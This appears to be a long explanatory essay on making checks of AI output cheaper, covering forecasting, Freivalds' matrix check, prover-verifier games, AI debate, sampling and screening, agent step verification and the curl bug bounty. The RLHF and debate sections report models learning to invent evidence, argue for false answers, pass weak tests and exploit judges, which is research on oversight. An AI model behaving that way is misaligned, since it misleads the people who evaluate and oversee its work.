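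Some forecasters point to profits instead. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. At fair odds, no betting strategy has more than about a one in 55,000 chance of doing that, so skill is a likely explanation. But newspapers write about the winners, and if half a million people had tried, up to nine could be expected to succeed by luck.

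A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Finding out whether the forecast was right still takes just as long.

### Short questions and long ones

The Cup covers four months. ForecastBench includes longer questions, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that most of those settled so far have the shortest horizons. Gilad's study of prediction markets found that they are less accurate the further away the event is.

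A forecaster can also build a good short-term record by always predicting that nothing will change, a habit that fails over longer periods. Suppose that each month there is a 2% chance that a government will abandon a certain policy. Someone who predicts that the policy will still be in place is right 92% of the time over four months, but only 9% of the time over ten years. Someone checking only short-term forecasts can't distinguish this person from one who understands what would make the government change its mind.

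Researchers have few ways to test long-range forecasts without waiting. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on 38 near-term questions. Developers can also ask an AI about past events as if they had not happened yet, but information about the outcome often leaks in. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, casts doubt on claims of superforecaster-level accuracy based on such tests.

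For the Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger asked FutureSearch's system how likely the rate of respiratory infections in the United States was to halve by 2040. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%. One of its reasons was that the country doesn't routinely count colds, so even in 2040 it may be impossible to tell whether the rate has halved.

### Advice about research

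A recommendation to pursue one line of research is also strategic advice. If the research succeeds, nobody learns whether another line would have succeeded sooner. Some research is hard to judge even after it is finished.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, by how people can evaluate it. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that experiments or formal methods such as proofs can check. For example, an experiment can show whether a training method makes today's models give fewer false answers. No such experiment can test an argument that the method will also work on far more capable systems, and such arguments belong to what he calls conceptual research. Carlsmith describes "humans think about it" as a "comparatively underpowered mode of evaluation" for this research.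 In a comment on the essay, he adds that human judgment has a better track record in sciences such as biology and physics than in philosophy or futurism.

Wei's verifier's law suggests that AI will improve more slowly at conceptual work. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists conditions that make it easy to train a model on a task, including that everyone agrees what a good solution is and that a check takes seconds. Conceptual research and business strategy rarely meet either condition. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can first do a great deal of experimental research on better ways to evaluate AI output, which would then help people judge AI's conceptual work.

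In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) judged open-ended research without relying on peer review, which they consider overstretched and erratic. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave AI agents the central question of each, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results and rejected both.

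The graders had already spent a long time on the same questions, so they could judge the answers far more easily than an outsider could. Someone who saw only that the code ran and the experiments finished might have accepted the answers. However, two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge an approach harshly when it differs from their own. Newer models have since appeared.

### Partial checks on advice

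Advice is easier to check if the adviser states the assumptions behind it. Suppose a company makes $10 million a year and wants to double its profits within five years by entering India, where it expects to earn $2 on each item. It would have to sell five million items a year there. If Indians buy 20 million such items a year, that is a quarter of the market. This calculation takes ten minutes and might be enough for the directors to reject the plan. Stated assumptions also show how much has to go right. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions that are each 80% likely to hold, all five will hold only about a third of the time. Even if every stated assumption holds, a plan can fail for a reason that nobody listed.

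The directors could judge the adviser sooner by checking predictions of early indicators, such as first-quarter sales, the share of shops that will reorder and the price that rivals will charge. Ten such predictions for each decision would give them 20 a year, and they would reach 180 in nine years instead of 90. The real gain is smaller, because predictions about the same project tend to fail together, and an adviser who predicts the first quarter well may predict the fifth year poorly. The directors should choose the indicators before the launch, so that the adviser can't point afterwards to whichever ones went up. An indicator can also improve while the outcome gets worse. For example, some heart drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but raised the death rate.

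A small trial that the company can reverse limits the damage from bad advice, and it can sometimes show roughly what would have happened otherwise. To test a four-day week, the company could move half its teams, chosen at random, to the new schedule for six months and compare them with the rest. For India, it could start in one city. Suppose that full entry would gain $5 million if the advice is good and lose $5 million if it is bad, with even odds, so that entering at once is worth nothing on average. A $200,000 trial with a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10% makes the plan worth $1.3 million on average:

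0.5 × 0.9 × $5m − 0.5 × 0.3 × $5m − $0.2m = $1.3m

A company can't try out a merger this way, and rivals who ignore a newcomer in one city may cut their prices when it expands to fifty cities.

Independent advisers can catch one another's mistakes, but adding more of them soon stops helping. In the spring contest, teams of two to ten bots did better against the professionals than the best bot alone. Teams of 30 or more were clearly weaker, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Asking the same chatbot three times doesn't give the directors three independent opinions, and neither does hiring three consultants who all use it.

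Disagreement between advisers is often more useful than agreement. If one adviser opposes entering the Indian market because she expects rivals to cut their prices, and another supports it because he expects them not to, the directors know to investigate how rivals are likely to respond.

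## Ways to make an expensive check cheaper

Checking the product of two large matrices can take about 6% of the work of recomputing it, with less than a one in a million chance of missing an error. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, A and B, in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, because each of the million numbers in the answer takes a thousand. Suppose a program returns a third matrix, C, as the product. A method that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 checks C without computing the product:

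1. Choose a random list of 1,000 digits, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by the list, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by the list.
4. Reject C if the results of steps 2 and 3 differ.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose C has 51 instead of 50. With the list (1, 0), steps 2 and 3 both give (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With the list (0, 1), step 2 gives (22, 50) and step 3 gives (22, 51), so the checker rejects C.

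A correct C always passes, and a wrong C fails for at least half of the possible lists. If C has a wrong number in its seventh column, changing the list's seventh digit from 0 to 1 while keeping the other digits the same changes the gap between the two results in the wrong number's row, so the gap can't be zero for both lists. Each round misses an error at most half the time, so the chance that 20 rounds with new random lists all miss it is at most 1 in 1,048,576. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes a million multiplications and each round does this three times, so 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications.

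The method works because "C is the product of A and B" is an exact specification, and because the producer can't predict the random lists. Someone who knew all 20 lists in advance could design a wrong matrix that passes every round. The check also uses every number in C. Recomputing 20 randomly chosen numbers would take even less work, but it would miss a single wrong number 99.998% of the time. A false sentence in an essay usually can't be detected from the other sentences, so methods for checking prose have weaker guarantees.

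### Preparing the check beforehand

When many answers to the same question will need checking, most of the work can be done before the first answer arrives. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives as examples an answer key for a maths competition and the test cases on Leetcode, a website of programming exercises. If a test suite takes ten hours to write and then checks 1,000 programs, the writing takes 36 seconds per program. Preparation sometimes helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers lets a checker quickly confirm many answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a name that isn't on the list may still be right. Preparation helps least with questions asked only once, such as whether a particular company should enter India.

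Answers can also get better at passing the prepared check without getting better in other ways. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people evaluating programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers then trained a small model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, and measured its real success with a full set averaging 34 tests. Ten students with programming experience judged programs from before and after the training, with ten minutes for each program and the option to run their own tests.

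The training barely improved the programs, but the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of them, and their miss rate rose by 18.3 points. Some of the new programs were partly wrong yet passed every test the students wrote, and the code had become harder to read. The researchers chose training tests that resembled the students' own, and the size of the effect depends on that choice. Still, a checker is safer with some tests that are kept out of training and hidden from the model, for the same reason that Freivalds' lists have to be random.

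### Asking for evidence with each claim

A user can ask the model to supply evidence along with its answer. This helps if the evidence lets the user confirm the answer quickly, but many explanations don't allow this. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the example of a maze. If an AI system highlights a path through the maze, a person can trace it to check that it works. A system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may list the factors that most influenced its prediction, but the list doesn't show whether the prediction is right.

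Fok and Weld collected 29 comparisons from earlier experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice and explanations. In five of them the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five people with AI did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and stated confidence were enough without the explanation. Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves, and the five successes cover only a few kinds of task, including mazes and trivia questions. As with sudokus, there may be a certificate only when the answer is yes, since a highlighted path that runs through a wall doesn't show that the maze has no way through.

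For factual questions, the useful evidence is a passage from a trusted source, so asking a model for the exact sentence and page number gives a reader more to check than asking for its reasoning. A reader who searches for evidence without such a reference may find only reasons to agree. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to research long GPT-4 answers online and gave half the participants research guidance that GPT-4 had also written. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

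In their other experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. Reading them helped when the model was wrong, but not overall.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, one of Fok and Weld's five successes, which had seemed to show that people could check a chatbot well by questioning it. On the study's factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy works less well as models become able to answer every question their users can.

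### Splitting the answer into small steps

A long argument is easier to examine in pieces. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a program that uses a language model to check mathematical solutions. It splits a solution in two at a suitable point, splits each part again, and looks for errors in the whole solution and in every piece. Most of the benefit came from the first two rounds of splitting, which produce up to four pieces.

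Pieces can be misleading on their own. The step "so n must be even" looks unjustified to a checker who hasn't seen the assumption three pages earlier. In a report on the four-day week, the meaning of "productivity" may change between two paragraphs that are each reasonable alone. OSVerify therefore gives the model the full problem and solution each time and tells it to concentrate on one piece. This uses more computing, and a person who worked the same way would save little reading.

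More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a checker has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step, a correct 30-step argument has only a 55% chance of passing.

### Looking for one error at a time

OSVerify limits false alarms by separating the search for errors from the judgment of each one. The model first lists possible errors, naming the faulty step and explaining why it might ruin the solution. It then classifies each one 16 times as imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. If the share of "serious" verdicts for any error reaches a threshold, the program rejects the solution. Otherwise the solution goes to a human expert.

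Nie and colleagues tested this on mathematical solutions whose correctness they already knew. They gave the model neither the reference answers nor any output from a proof assistant. They chose fairly weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, to imitate cases where the problem is too hard for the checker to solve. They compared the method with voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times.

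The threshold was set so that each method rejected at most 5% of the correct solutions, because correct solutions to hard problems are rare and discarding one is a serious loss. On research-level problems, voting with gpt-oss-120b missed 64.1% of the wrong solutions, while OSVerify missed 42.0%. Extra training for the part of OSVerify that judges errors lowered this to 37.7%. On average across the tests, OSVerify left people with 46% fewer wrong solutions to read than voting did, or 57% fewer with the extra training.

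If one solution in 20 is right and an expert needs 50 hours to referee each one, reading everything takes 1,000 hours per right solution found. At the rates for research-level problems, voting would reduce this to about 690 hours and OSVerify to about 470. The results might be worse on new problems, because the researchers tested the methods on the same solutions they used to choose the thresholds.

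A confirmed serious error is a good reason to reject a solution, but finding no error doesn't show that the solution is right. Even with OSVerify, 42% of the wrong research-level solutions passed. The same model also looks for errors and judges them, so it may miss some errors at both stages. With stronger models, the program found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions held after revision, so a real mistake doesn't always refute a result.

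When a check finds nothing, the checker can plant errors to estimate what it would have missed. Leike suggested making a flawed version of a real answer and giving each checker either the original or the flawed version at random, with or without an aid. If checkers find 15 of 20 planted errors, the miss rate for errors like those is about 25%. The true miss rate could be higher because, as Leike acknowledged, errors that people plant may be easier to find than the ones a model makes.

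### Training models to write checkable answers

Wen and colleagues found that training on people's ratings, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can make prose as well as code harder to check. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. After the model was trained with a reward that imitated human judgments, people accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. With a reward based on public ratings of chatbots, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

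The model had barely improved at the task in either case. It had learned to pick out favourable evidence, invent evidence and build consistent arguments for false answers. It was a small model from 2023, and people with more time might have caught more errors, but many users are in a hurry.

Training a model only for correct answers can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to get the right answer to grade-school maths problems. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable, and people with 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate.

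Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model (the prover) against a much smaller one (the verifier). They told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. They rewarded a helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier rated convincing, and a sneaky one for wrong solutions that the verifier rated convincing. In each round, they trained the verifier on solutions from earlier provers, including the sneaky ones, and then trained the prover against the new verifier.

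Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly, although the training had used the small verifier and not people. The results depended on the two models' relative size, measured by the computing used in their initial training. Training worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth as much as the prover, but the solutions were hard to follow when it had used a ten-thousandth as much or the same amount.

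Kirchner's readable model was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. To reduce this loss of accuracy, Kim and Lee use two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution to make it easier to check without changing the answer. In their test, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, while a single model they trained in roughly Kirchner's way was right 22.3% of the time. They didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check.

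Both experiments used school maths problems with known answers, which the training required. A business plan has no known answer, and a model trained on school maths may not write plans that people can check.

### Debate between models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

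Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little a judge may need to read. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. One writes down the result of every step, and the other points to one step they claim is wrong. The judge reads about 20 bits to identify the step and three more for its result and two inputs, then rejects the calculation if the step is wrong. Doubling the number of steps adds only one bit.

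Debate can also settle some claims for which nobody knows a short certificate. If one debater says that a huge sudoku has no solution, the other can win by producing one. In theory, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

These results assume that the question has an exact definition and that the debaters can compute anything. Real debaters can't, so a dishonest one may build an argument so complicated that the honest one knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Later versions of the theory relax the assumption of unlimited computing. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), one version requires only a feasible amount of computing from both the debaters and the judge. Another, called prover-estimator debate, addresses the problem of overly complicated arguments. According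 to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), it guarantees that, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing as a dishonest one. The paper also warns that even an honest debate can disclose information that it shouldn't.

Experiments with human judges are more modest. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, on which about half the participants started with a mistaken general belief. Both compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. The table gives the share of right judgments before and after.

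| Experiment | Judge | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% to 90.4% | Not tested |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% to 78.9% | 84.4% to 76.6% |

Debate helped people in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. Still, 57.6% accuracy is a weak result, since guessing between two answers is right half the time, and Carro's debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. Combining several people's votes after the debate did better, raising accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the question with one another added nothing. For Claude Sonnet 4, the fall after debate could be due to chance.

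Debate also takes time. Each of Rahman's sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so a judge would need about 18 hours for 100 claims. That would produce about seven more correct judgments, at more than two and a half hours per additional correct judgment.

Carro and colleagues also summarise other studies of debate. In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but otherwise it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In a 2026 study, training models through debate with a weaker AI judge improved the models' mathematical accuracy, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another 2026 study, training through debate led to less reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task, than a standard method that relies on AI feedback.

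In the theory, a debate always ends at a step the judge can check. But a debate about entering the Indian market may end at the question of how rivals will respond, and the directors cannot look up the answer.

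## Deciding what to check when not everything can be checked

Even a quick check takes time or money, and people who use AI output usually have more of it than they can check. Someone with a single claim only has to decide whether checking it is worthwhile, but someone with thousands also has to decide which ones to check.

### A single claim

Suppose a small exporter asks a chatbot which customs code applies to a shipment. A broker charges $100 for a code that is always right, so using a right code from the chatbot saves $100. Using a wrong one costs $1,000 in fines and delays. A clerk can compare the chatbot's code with old shipments, and if the clerk rejects it, the exporter pays the broker.

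Let p be the chance that the claim is right, B the gain from acting on a right claim and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. The check catches a share s of wrong claims, has a false alarm rate f and costs c. The average results are:

- using the claim unchecked: pB − (1 − p)L
- using it only if it passes the check: p(1 − f)B − (1 − p)(1 − s)L − c

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that checking beats unchecked use when

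(1 − p)sL − pfB > c

The first term is the average loss the check prevents, and the second is the average gain lost when it rejects correct claims.

If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, and the clerk catches 80% of wrong codes and rejects 5% of right ones, the check on average prevents $40 of losses and loses $4.75 by rejecting right codes, so it is worth up to $35.25. The exporter should pay for a check that costs $20 but not for one that costs $60.

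Now suppose that a wrong code loses $3,000. Using the code unchecked then loses $55 on average, so the exporter would do better to ignore the chatbot and pay the broker. Using only codes that the clerk passes gains $60.25 before the clerk's own cost, so a $60 check roughly breaks even. A $100 check still beats unchecked use by the formula above, but the exporter would lose about $40 on average. A $120 check loses even more, and the exporter should not use the code. A check is worth paying for only if it beats both using the claim unchecked and not using it at all.

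| Loss from a wrong code | Average result, unchecked | Average result if the clerk passes it, before the clerk's cost | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $90 | $89.25 | Nothing |
| $1,000 | $45 | $80.25 | $35.25 |
| $1,900 | $0 | $71.25 | $71.25 |
| $3,000 | −$55 | $60.25 | $60.25 |
| $10,000 | −$405 | −$9.75 | Nothing |

The check is worth most at a loss of $1,900, where the exporter would otherwise be undecided about using the code. At $100, the clerk's false alarms cost more than the errors the clerk catches, so even a free check does harm. At $10,000, the few wrong codes the clerk misses are so expensive that even a free check would not make the chatbot worth using. If the clerk caught 95% of wrong codes, however, using the chatbot with the check would bring an average gain of $65.25 before the clerk's cost.

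The value of a check also depends on how good the model is. If an error would cost $1,000 and a check costs $20, checking is the best choice when the code has about a 75% to 97% chance of being right. Below that range the exporter should go to the broker, and above it the exporter should use the code unchecked. So a user who stops checking when a model improves may be choosing sensibly, even though some wrong claims will get through.

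This calculation needs an estimate of p, and the next section discusses how to get one without checking. The calculation also uses averages, which suit an exporter with hundreds of shipments a year. If a single wrong claim would bankrupt a firm, the firm should pay more for a check than the formula suggests.

### Sampling a batch

Suppose a retailer has a model assign customs codes to 10,000 products, and a careful check takes two hours per product. Checking them all would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's work. The retailer can instead check a random sample to estimate how often the model is wrong.

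If 300 randomly chosen codes all turn out to be right, the retailer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 10,000 are wrong, by the same arithmetic as for random tests of a program. Checking the sample takes 600 hours. It would take about as long for a batch of a million, because the confidence depends on the number of items checked, not on their share of the batch.

Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks, or 6,000 hours. The limit is also higher if the checker misses errors. If the checker catches only 80% of wrong codes, 300 clean checks put the error rate below about 1.25%.

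The retailer may not need such a tight limit. Using unchecked output makes money on average as long as the error rate is below B / (B + L). With a gain (B) of $100 and a loss (L) of $1,000, that is about 9%, and 32 clean checks are enough to rule out anything higher. With a loss of $3,000, the break-even rate is about 3.2% and the retailer needs 92 clean checks. It should therefore work out which error rate would change its decision before choosing the sample size.

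Checking a sample measures the error rate but corrects very few errors. A batch with an error rate just under 1% still contains almost 100 wrong codes, and the retailer doesn't know where they are. The result also applies only to the batch the sample came from. If the developer replaces the model, or the retailer starts selling a different kind of product, the retailer needs to check a new sample.

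### Checking the riskiest first

A retailer that wants to correct errors should check the codes most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 codes are wrong and there is time to check 300. Checking 300 at random finds about three of the wrong codes. If a simple program can pick out 1,000 unusual products that include 60 of the wrong codes, checking 300 of those at random finds about 18.

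The chance of an error is only part of the risk. A code with a 1% chance of being wrong and a loss of $20,000 carries an average loss of $200, while one with a 10% chance and a loss of $500 carries an average loss of $50. The first deserves checking before the second if both checks take an hour. If the first takes ten hours, the second is the better use of the checker's time, because it removes $50 of risk per hour and the first removes only $20. (This assumes that the checks catch every error and raise no false alarms. Otherwise the checker should use the formula for a single claim and divide by the hours.)

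Checking only the riskiest items gives a misleading picture of the rest. In the example, 6% of the unusual products have wrong codes, six times the rate for the whole batch. Underestimating the error rate is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the program doesn't recognise a new kind of error, the checker will find nothing wrong among the items the program picks out and may conclude that the whole batch is sound. Using some of the checks on a random sample, say 50 of the 300, gives the retailer a chance of discovering the new errors.

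### How much a quick screen can help

Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, works out how much a quick screen can achieve when someone can screen K items but carefully check only n of them. A share r of the items are worth checking, in the sense that a careful check would teach the checker something. Whatever method the checker uses to choose, the share of checks that turn out to be worthwhile can't exceed

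r + 0.59 × √(J × K / n)

J measures the quality of the screen in bits. It is zero if the screen's results are unrelated to whether an item is worth checking. When J is above zero, the ceiling rises as the checker screens more items for each one checked.

For example, a newspaper receives 10,000 leaked documents, of which 1% are useful, and a reporter has time to read 100. Reading at random turns up one useful document on average. A perfect screen would have a J of about 0.08, but a screen with a J of only 0.001 could still raise the number of useful documents found to at most about 20, or 20% of those read.

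The newspaper would probably find far fewer than 20 useful documents. Lei You also calculates the result when someone with a weak screen scores every item and checks those with the highest scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the reporter finds about two useful documents, which is twice as many as by reading at random but far below the ceiling.

The value of screening more items depends on how far the highest scores stand above the rest, because the reporter reads only the documents at the top. With a million similar documents and the reporter still reading 100, the screen's advantage over random reading would grow by only about half if the scores followed a bell curve. It would more than triple if they followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of four, in which a few documents score far above the rest. Lei You suggests doubling the number of screened items to see whether the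 best few improve. If they hardly do, further screening is unlikely to be worth much.

The analysis assumes that the items are independent, that every careful check costs the same and that nobody is trying to fool the screen. The last assumption would fail if someone had planted forgeries among leaked documents.

### When real finds become rare

Screening can also run into trouble when most of the good items have already been found. *NOVA* analyses a system that generates candidates, such as possible drug molecules, checks them and keeps the ones that pass. Let g be the share of its output that is both right and new, and w the share that is wrong. The rest repeats earlier finds. With s and f as before, the share of newly kept items that are false is about

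w(1 − s) / (w(1 − s) + g(1 − f))

Suppose that half of the output is wrong, and that the check misses 1% of wrong items and rejects 10% of right ones. If 10% of the output is both right and new, about 5% of the new items that pass the check are wrong. If only 1% of the output is right and new, that share rises to about 36%, and at 0.1% it rises to about 85%, even though the check is no less accurate. To bring the share back to 5%, the check would have to miss only about one wrong item in 10,000.

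This is the same effect that makes most positive tests for a rare disease wrong. *NOVA* adds that success causes this effect, because each find leaves fewer for the system to make. A laboratory that trusted its check because the first hundred molecules worked could be badly misled by the next hundred. If developers also train the model on the items it has kept, a false item can make similar false items more common.

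Finding more discoveries also requires generating more attempts. If the chance of generating each possible discovery falls steeply enough from the easiest to the hardest, finding twice as many can take four times as many attempts. The exact figure depends on how steep the fall is, which the mathematics doesn't determine for any real field.

*NOVA* gives no general rule for dividing a budget between generating and checking, explaining that any such rule depends on how well a system can rank its candidates. The screening analysis models ranking in one simple way, but a laboratory would have to measure how good its own screen is. *NOVA* also treats checking errors as independent and leaves out the time experiments take.

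### Choosing which steps to check

A coding agent is a model that works on a programming task by itself, in steps such as opening files, editing them and running tests. A bad early step can waste many later ones. Checking every step might prevent this, but makes the whole job more expensive.

In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide which of an agent's steps to check. The small model scores the agent's proposed step, and if the score is high enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the agent proposes alternatives, and the small model picks the best. They tested the method on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified with an agent built on the model MiniMax-M2.7.

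| Method | Problems solved | Cost compared with no checking | Steps checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.5% | 1.00 | None |
| The agent compares three options at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 | All |
| The agent does the whole task three times and picks one result | 75.9% | 3.50 | None |
| The small model chooses which steps to check | 77.2% | 1.09 | 3.4% |

The gain of 1.7 percentage points is not much larger than the variation between runs, about one point. But the method also raised the score of a second agent, built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost, even though the researchers had not trained the small model on that agent's steps. The tests in SWE-bench Verified have the flaws described in the section on code, so some of the problems counted as solved may not have been.

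In an earlier trial, Zou and colleagues compared simpler ways of choosing which steps to check. When they checked every fifth step, 21% of all steps, the agent solved 75.0% of the problems, slightly fewer than with no checking. When they checked only the steps where the agent finished its work, 4% of all steps, it solved 76.6%. These were single runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but they give no reason to think that more checks are better.

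Zou and colleagues also calculated when checking would pay for itself by shortening the agent's work. They assumed that the text an agent reads costs four times as much in total as the text it writes, and that rereading costs a fifth of the normal price. Then a step at which the agent itself compares three options costs about 2.92 times as much as an ordinary step. If a share k of the steps include this comparison, the average step costs 1 + 1.92k times as much as an ordinary one, and the number of steps must fall by a fraction 1 − 1/(1 + 1.92k) to break even.

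| Share of steps checked | Shortening needed if the agent does the checking | Shortening needed if the checker is free |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 3% |
| 15% | 22% | 10% |
| 100% | 66% | 42% |

Even checking every step shortened the agents' work by at most 17% with MiniMax-M2.7 and 19% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the checking took far more work than it saved.

Most users don't need to break even on cost, because they also care about how many problems the agent solves. If an unchecked attempt costs $1, then 100 attempts with the small model cost about $9 more and solve 1.7 more problems, or roughly $5 for each extra solution. That is a good price if a programmer would otherwise spend an hour on the problem. The true price is a little higher, because Zou and colleagues counted the small model as free to run.

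### When somebody else pays

These calculations assume that one person pays for the check and bears the loss. Suppose instead that a shipping agent uses a chatbot to choose customs codes for clients, and that the clients bear nine-tenths of the $1,000 loss from a wrong code. With the same chatbot and clerk, a check would on average save the agent $4 in losses but give up $4.75 in gains. So even a free check isn't worth it to the agent, but a check would be worth up to $35.25 if the agent bore the whole loss.

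People who publish false articles usually bear none of the cost of checking them. *VEX-Bench* measured the cost of generating and checking such articles, using 5,880 requests to seven models for misleading articles on subjects such as health, politics and finance. An AI agent with web search then checked the articles the models produced. On average, an article cost 1.45 cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check, a ratio of 12.4.

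The ratio of checking cost to generation cost ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive model to 169 for the cheapest. Nearly all of that variation came from generation, which cost between 0.13 and 4.34 cents, while checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article. About two-thirds of the checking cost was for web searches. As generation gets cheaper, the ratio will keep rising unless searching gets cheaper too.

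These ratios would probably be higher if people did the fact-checking. A fact-checker who earns $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on an article costs $5, about 345 times the average cost of generating it. The AI agent also couldn't settle claims that needed an expert or information that isn't public, so the cost of fully checking some articles is unknown.

Fact-checkers can't examine everything, so they start with articles that make specific claims, look authoritative and could do harm. *VEX-Bench* scored AI-generated articles on signs like these, and many scored highly. This is a weakness of checking the riskiest items first, because an article that looks urgent can take up an hour that a fact-checker would have spent on something more important.

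### The curl bug bounty

In April 2019 the curl project, which maintains a free program for transferring data over the internet, began paying people who reported security flaws in the program. It ended these payments at the end of January 2026. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, as saying that the "never-ending slop submissions" took a serious mental toll and sometimes took a long time to debunk.

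The curl project's payments for bug reports attracted careless AI-written ones because even a small chance of a reward can be worth more than a report costs to write. As an illustration, if the reward is $500 and a careless report has a one in 100 chance of earning it, the report is worth $5 on average to its sender and costs a few cents to write. If each report takes the project an hour to examine, it spends 100 hours for every careless report that earns the reward. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that, according to the project's notice, a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith.

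Stenberg had tried other remedies first. According to LWN, he changed the submission form so that it asked whether the reporter had used AI. That worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning people did little because they could open a new account the next day. Naming them in public helped somewhat, but not enough.

AI use was also an unreliable sign of a bad report. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections, all of which a rule against AI-assisted reports would have rejected. Ending the payments makes careless reports less profitable without rejecting good ones, but it takes the reward away from people who did careful work.

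A project could instead ask for a small deposit and return it if the report proves reasonable. In the example above, a deposit of just over $5 would make careless reports unprofitable, while someone whose reports are reasonable 80% of the time would lose about $1 on average. But some people with a real flaw to report wouldn't bother to pay, and a missed security flaw can cost far more than an hour of somebody's time.

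### Overloaded reviewers

Scientific journals and conferences depend on mostly unpaid reviewers. Ma points out that this system can last only while the total work of checking papers stays within what the reviewers can do. For example, a conference with 20,000 submissions, three reviewers for each and five hours per review needs 300,000 hours of reviewing. If submissions double and the number of reviewers doesn't, each reviewer has to work twice as many hours or halve the time spent on each review.

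Some reviewers are already passing the work of checking to others. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. A reviewer who submits such a review saves hours, but the authors and editors then have to check whether its criticisms are sound.

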